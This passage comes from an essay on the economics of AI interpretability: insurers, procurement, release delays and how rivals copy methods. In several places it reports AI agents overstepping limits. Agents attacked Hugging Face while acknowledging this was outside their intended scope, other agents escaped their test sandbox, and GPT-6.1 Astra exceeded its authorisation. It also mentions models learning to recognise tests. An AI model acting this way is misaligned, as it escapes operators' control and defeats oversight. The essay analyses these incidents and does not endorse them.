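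The only federal arrangement is a voluntary White House accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and under it they would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, the president presented it as self-policing. Because it has no legal force, an auditor who demanded evidence from a model's internals would depend on the company's willingness to provide it.

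### What a delayed release costs

Even if no rule required it, developers might pay to understand their models' internals if that helped them release models sooner. In September 2026, after internal safety tests, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI also paused work on its most capable models that month. A developer that could find and directly repair such a fault inside the model might have kept to its schedule while a competitor was still retraining.

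The value of this ability per release is roughly

V = p · w · g

where p is the chance that a serious fault holds up a release, w is the number of weeks that knowledge of internals would save, and g is the extra profit the new model earns each week. If p is 25%, w is 3 and g is $50 million (all invented), V is $37.5 million. Four releases a year would then bring in $150 million, enough to pay for a large research team. The result depends heavily on w, the number for which there is the least evidence.

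The incidents of 2026 suggest that w was often close to zero. People discovered the attack on Hugging Face because of what the agents did, and the agents had also written down their reasoning, so nobody needed a probe to see it. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and decided to continue.

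The investigators struggled with the volume of evidence and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three similar cases. A probe that ruled out nine in ten runs would have left about 14,000 to read. But language models can read many transcripts at once, so this would have saved more money than time.

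The repairs also had little to do with the models' internals. The OpenAI agents got out of their test environment through an unknown flaw in the software that connected it to the internet, and OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it strengthened security. Anthropic's models reached outside systems because someone had misconfigured the test environment, and knowing more about a model's features would not have fixed either problem.

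GPT-6.1 Astra is a better case for the argument, because its tendency to exceed its authority is a fault in the model. Studying the model's internals might reveal which training examples rewarded the behaviour, as Goodfire's analysis of preference data did for invented links, though the repair in that case was incomplete.

Understanding a model's internals could also help a developer check a repair. Suppose OpenAI retrains the model and it passes every test. It may have stopped exceeding its authority, or it may have learned to recognise tests. Anthropic faced a version of this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and examined it by suppressing the model's suspicion that it was being tested. A developer that can tell which change occurred could release the model with some confidence, while one that can't has to run more tests or accept the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of alignment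 methods at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. He was describing what developers will need, and his company has invested in interpretability, but his point fits the problem of checking a repair well.

The delay seems to have been fairly short. By December 2026, about two months after OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1, Zvi Mowshowitz was comparing GPT 6.2 Astra with its rivals. A faster diagnosis could have saved at most those two months.

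Better tools for examining model internals can also delay releases. A developer that uses them will sometimes find faults that its competitors would have missed before release. If it then holds the model back, it loses weeks of sales. It makes up for that loss only if its competitors' faults later come to light and cost them more, through lost customers, lawsuits or a regulator's intervention.

### Insurers

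Insurers have a financial interest in knowing how a model might fail, and some have responded to not knowing by moving to limit their coverage. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims arising from AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. One underwriter told the newspaper that the models' outputs were too much of a black box. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

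Insurers cover many things they don't understand in detail. They sold fire insurance long before anyone understood the chemistry of combustion, because they had records of how often buildings burned. With enough claims data, an insurer could price AI failures in the same way, without relying on interpretability to make models less opaque. But the data is scarce, and models change so quickly that last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's risk.

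Faults shared by many customers are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for $1 million each, and each has a 0.1% chance of a total loss each year. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than about $20 million, so it can charge a modest premium. Now suppose all 10,000 companies use the same model, and the 0.1% is the chance of a single fault that hits them all. The expected payment is still $10 million, but in one year out of a thousand the insurer owes $10 billion. Few insurers could survive that, so they exclude the risk or charge far more than the average loss.

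Evidence from model internals could in principle help insurers, who need to know whether a model contains a fault that could affect all of its users at once. A customer's own testing shows how the model behaves in that customer's business. Only someone with access to the weights can look for such a fault in the internals. If a frontier developer could rule out certain faults this way, its customers might be able to get cheaper insurance than its rivals' customers.

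That would require a guarantee that no developer can give. An insurer facing a possible $10 billion loss would get little reassurance from a probe that catches 90% of known problems. It can protect itself more simply by capping its total payout for any one model or spreading its policies across customers of different developers.

Munich Re has insured companies against the underperformance of AI systems since 2018. The Canadian startup Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. According to their public descriptions, these companies rely on performance tests, security controls and audits of how a customer uses the system. None of them advertises a lower premium for customers whose supplier can explain its model's internals. Such a discount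 would be the first sign of a market, and an insurer would probably want several years of claims showing that these models fail less often before offering one.

### Public money and public contracts

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) told the American officials drafting a national AI plan that leadership in AI would come from understanding it. They compared today's closed developers to AOL, which controlled Internet access for millions of people before Google, Amazon and Meta overtook it by making the web useful and understandable. The comparison uses the word "interpretable" loosely, since Google succeeded by ranking web pages and did not need to explain how other companies' servers worked.

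Their practical point, that outside researchers need access to the internals of developers' models, is stronger. When they wrote, recent research on reasoning models concentrated on R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the internals of its models. They proposed that developers let researchers run analysis code next to a model on secure computers, so that outsiders could study its calculations without being able to copy its weights. They also asked for public funding, dedicated computers and a working group on standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two of the four had something to gain, since David Bau directs a project that provides this kind of access and Tom McGrath is a founder of Goodfire.

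In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommended a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the defence research agency DARPA, and priority for these subjects in the next national research plan. Public research money helps the field, but it gives a frontier developer an edge only if that developer can use the results before others do.

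Government purchasing rules could increase sales for developers that understand their models better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that agencies prefer interpretable systems for high-stakes work and count a lack of understanding as a cost when they compare bids. Suppose one developer bids $10 million and another, whose model is better understood, bids $11 million. If the agency adds $2 million to the first bid for the expected cost of unexplained failures and $500,000 to the second, the totals are $12 million and $11.5 million, and the second developer wins. Its better understanding is then worth up to $1.5 million on this contract.

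The memo acknowledges that this depends on ranking systems by interpretability, which is currently difficult. It suggests that NIST could start developing measures, but calls this potentially premature. Without a measure, an agency would have to rely on developers' descriptions of their own research, and a losing bidder could reasonably challenge its decision.

The main federal rules for buying language models require agencies to choose models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The rules come from an executive order of July 2025 and guidance that the White House budget office issued that December. Vendors can demonstrate neutrality with documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and the order directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. For this purpose, the government treats internals as a trade secret to protect and does not ask for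 evidence from them. Low prices have also given agencies little reason to pay for an understanding of internals. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered the government a year of their chatbots for $1.

Defence and intelligence agencies are the most likely exception, since they have the money and do work in which a rare error could be disastrous. The memo mentions that such buyers could use an advance market commitment, a government promise to buy a product at a set price if anyone manages to make it. Governments have used such commitments to encourage companies to develop vaccines. For interpretability, the commitment would pay developers for a result that commercial customers can't yet buy. The government would first have to specify the result, for example a tool that finds at least 95% of the faults independent testers have planted in a model, with few false alarms. Developers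 could then decide whether the payment was worth the research.

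## Whether rivals can copy the advantage

If a developer built a tool good enough to earn such a payment, its rivals would want one too. Economist Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why they could often get it. Knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce. Anyone who uses it reveals some of it, and employees who change jobs spread more. Selling it is also paradoxical, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Arrow concluded that companies left to themselves will do less research than would be best for society.

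### What the companies publish

Leading AI companies have made much of their interpretability knowledge public. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had published all of its interpretability work. In May 2025, the company also released software for tracing circuits, which anyone can run on openly available models. That December, Google DeepMind released what Axios calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far.

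Probes show how ideas travel between competitors. In 2025 a team at Anthropic proposed a way to stop a probe from missing a short harmful passage in a very long text. It replaces the ordinary average of the token scores with a running one:

m_j = 0.5 · s_j + 0.5 · m_(j−1)

Here s_j is the probe's score for token j, and m_(j−1) is the running average through the previous token. The detector uses the highest value that m reaches. If harmless tokens score −1 and harmful ones 10, as in the earlier example, five harmful tokens in a row raise m from −1 to about 9.7, however long the rest of the text is.

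Kramár and colleagues at Google used this design as one of the baselines for their own probes and built on the Anthropic team's work on cascades. They published their results as "a case study for other frontier language model developers". Rivals got the formulas and some practical advice. For example, a probe's random starting weights affected the result so much that it was worth training many copies and keeping the best.

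The companies may be less willing to share work they consider more valuable. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay gives a company a head start while still letting its researchers publish.

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked in *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?* (1990) why companies pay for findings that others can use. One of his answers was that doing basic research gets a company into a network of people who exchange what they know. Another was that a company needs its own researchers to understand and judge what outsiders discover.

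Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that research produces new knowledge and also builds a company's ability to use other people's, which they called absorptive capacity. Copying is therefore easy mainly for companies that already do similar work. According to Axios, every frontier developer now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. These companies can copy one another quite easily, while a newcomer without such a team would take longer. Simple findings take less prior research to copy, as the quick spread of the attention-sink fix showed.

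### People who move

Anthropic's interpretability programme began with people from a rival, OpenAI. Amodei was vice president of research there until the end of 2020, when he left with his future co-founders. One of them, Chris Olah, had led OpenAI's interpretability research. Goodfire says its team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The law does little to slow the spread of knowledge to rivals in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Goodfire are based. Courts there do not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Researchers who leave may not take documents, but they still know which experiments failed.

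Companies can try to regain lost expertise through hiring or acquisitions. The Information reports that Cammarata, the Goodfire researcher who interested Altman, used to work at OpenAI.

### A supplier that sells to everyone

In April 2025, the same month Amodei promised a unique advantage in his essay, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability to others. Goodfire raised $50 million less than a year after its founding, according to *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In a statement quoted by Verdict, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

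Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire, 2% of the funding round, according to reporting by The Information relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*). That is enough to signal support for the field but not to control what Goodfire sells or to whom. Goodfire's announcement of its $150 million round in February 2026, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, does not name Anthropic among the investors. That round valued the company at $1.25 billion.

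The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its AI had caused security breaches. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. The two sides did not agree on a sale. According to IT之家, Goodfire's management thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several developers.

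This is useful evidence about the fourth premise. If exclusive use of Goodfire's tools were worth more to OpenAI than what Goodfire could earn by selling to every developer, OpenAI could have offered a price that Goodfire had good reason to accept. OpenAI may have been unwilling to pay that much, which would suggest that exclusive use isn't worth that much to it. But Goodfire's founders may have had other reasons to stay independent, and the $5 billion was a proposal in private talks, so the exact figure is weak evidence.

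OpenAI instead partnered with Goodfire, naming it on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four outside organisations that would assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". Within 19 months of Anthropic's investment, the startup had agreed to help one of Anthropic's main rivals.

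David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) argues that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things a company needs to sell it, such as factories, distribution and service. His best-known example is the British company EMI, which brought the CT scanner to the American market in 1973. Within six years, EMI had lost the lead to competitors such as General Electric, which already had the sales and service networks that hospitals relied on. EMI left the business soon after.

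For interpretability, the complementary assets are a leading model, the computers to run it and millions of users. A probe that saves a cent per conversation is worth far more to a company with a billion conversations a week than to the startup that designed it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have these assets, so each can profit from interpretability no matter who invents the methods.

### What a developer can keep to itself

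The most obvious private asset is access to a closed model's activations. Goodfire can study OpenAI's models with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes Goodfire's "deep access" as the vaguest of the four arrangements and reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research, another assessor, to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". A developer can evidently bring in outside experts and still control what they see.

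Outsiders without access to frontier models may not know whether their methods work at the largest scale. In November 2026 Goodfire presented a method that uses probes during training to reward a model for solving a problem properly instead of cheating. Booth reports that Goodfire had tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Goodfire is betting that larger models represent concepts more cleanly. A frontier developer could check this on its own models and keep the result secret.

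This barrier keeps out startups, academics and customers, but it gives frontier developers little advantage over one another. Google can use Gemini's own activations to improve Gemini, so it does not need Claude's.

Tools fitted to one model are also hard for rivals to reuse. A probe learns a direction in that model's activations, and the same direction means something else in another model. If an Anthropic employee took every probe to Google, Google could not simply attach them to Gemini. But Anthropic faces much the same problem when it trains its next model and has to fit the tools again. The method for making the tools carries over from one model to the next, and papers and former employees can pass it on to rivals.

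Accumulated experience, including data, can also make the advantage harder to copy. Google's probes needed examples of cyberattacks and legitimate security questions, as well as real user traffic with personal details removed. The team also describes training probes on very long inputs as a difficult engineering problem, even with strong infrastructure. Few startups have the same resources, though Anthropic and OpenAI do.

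Experience may also be getting easier to acquire. Google's automated search has already matched a probe its researchers designed by hand. Goodfire's Silico can plan and run experiments and replicate published research on a customer's own model, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. Ten seats on Silico cost $120,000 a year, less than the salary of one experienced researcher. If such tools work well, a company could rent some of the absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal thought it had to build itself.

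Unpublished methods, the last private asset, are the hardest to assess because outsiders can't tell how many exist. Other industries give some idea of how long secrets last. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that within about a year, rivals generally learned in detail how a new product or process worked.

### Open models and outside sellers

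The barriers around activations don't apply to models with open weights. Anyone who downloads such a model can record every activation, train probes and sell the result. Some developers publish more than the weights. The research institute Ai2, for example, releases its post-training data and recipes, which let Goodfire trace a model's faults to individual training examples.

A business that uses a closed model is limited to the inspection tools its developer offers. The developer has a reason not to sell access to the model's activations, since they would be very useful for training a cheaper imitation. Outside sellers might eventually offer better inspection tools for open models than any one company offers for its own, because more people can work on open models. Frontier developers would then also have to compete on interpretability, where open models would have the advantage.

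### Two equal developers

The value of these barriers depends on how long they last. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have equally good models, equal computing power and the same number of customers. Each spends $4 billion a year running its models and releases a new one every 13 weeks. Alder then gains a perfect reading of its model, meaning it can find anything the model represents and see how the model uses it.

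Suppose this cuts Alder's running costs by 20%, or $800 million a year. That is about what a developer would save by removing all the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers. Suppose also that Alder finds faults during training rather than afterwards, so it releases a new model every 10 weeks. Both gains are well beyond what current tools have delivered.

If Birch needs six months to build Alder's method after learning it, Birch matches Alder six months after Alder publishes. If Alder instead keeps the method secret and it leaks after a year, as in Mansfield's survey, Birch matches Alder after eighteen months.

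| After two years | Alder publishes | Alder keeps it secret |
|---|---|---|
| Time until Birch matches the method | 6 months | 18 months |
| Cost saving Alder keeps as profit | $400 million | $1.2 billion |
| Cost savings passed on to customers | $2.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Alder's lead in releasing models | 6 weeks | 18 weeks |

Prices barely move while only Alder has the method. Alder can keep its customers by charging no more than Birch, so it can leave its price unchanged and keep the savings. Once Birch has the same costs, the two companies can undercut each other until customers receive both companies' savings, which total $1.6 billion a year. Publishing the method triples customers' gain and cuts Alder's to a third. If Alder's interpretability team costs $200 million a year, Alder's remaining gain just covers the team, not counting anything it gains from speed.

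Speed is different because the lead grows for as long as Birch is slower. After six months, Alder has completed 2.6 development cycles and Birch 2. Birch then matches Alder's pace of 10 weeks per cycle but remains 0.6 of a cycle, or six weeks, behind. If Birch took 18 months to match that pace, the gap would be 1.8 cycles. Birch can close the gap only by becoming faster than Alder, skipping a generation or learning from Alder's models by another route.

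Even a lead of a few months, such as 18 weeks, can matter. Amodei told CFR that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, and arguably missed the chance to "seize the ChatGPT moment" as a result.

The result depends on the assumption about cycles. If computers limit how fast Alder can train, finding faults earlier will not save three weeks per release. Birch also has an interpretability team, so it might find the method on its own. If that took three months, Alder would keep only $200 million and a three-week lead, even with perfect secrecy.

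The experiment also leaves out the customers Amodei had in mind, who would pay extra for explanations and are harder to sell to if the method is secret. A hospital that wants proof that a model will not make a certain error can't rely on a method that nobody outside Alder has examined, so Alder faces Arrow's paradox. It can benefit from a saving on computation without revealing how it works, but it has to show some evidence to charge for trustworthiness. An audit with planted faults could help, since the auditor could publish Alder's score without describing its method. But Birch would also learn from a high score that the problem can be solved, which is often the most useful thing for a competitor to know.

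### What Amodei was asking his rivals to do

Amodei announced an advantage from understanding model internals and urged rivals to remove it by investing in the same research, which they might have a financial reason to do. Suppose that exclusive knowledge of internals would shift $100 million in profit from the company without it to the company with it, and that the research costs $30 million. If Anthropic invests, a rival loses $100 million by doing nothing but only $30 million by investing too. If Anthropic doesn't invest, the rival gains $70 million by investing alone. The rival does better by investing in either case, and so does Anthropic. If both invest, neither gains an advantage and each is $30 million worse off than if neither had invested, but the field gets twice as much research as it would from one company.

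Publishing research weakens the pressure on rivals to do their own. If the research costs $30 million and a rival can copy the published results for $10 million, the rival saves $20 million by letting Anthropic do the work first. The warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore carries less weight the more the company publishes, and it takes pride in publishing everything. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests the problem is somewhat smaller, because a rival with no researchers of its own may spend nearly as much copying the research as doing it.

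Anthropic has welcomed imitation before. Amodei told CFR that other companies adopted versions of its responsible scaling policy within a few months of its release. The policy requires stricter safety measures as models become more capable. He cited their adoption of it as an example of Anthropic leading the industry, not as a lost advantage.
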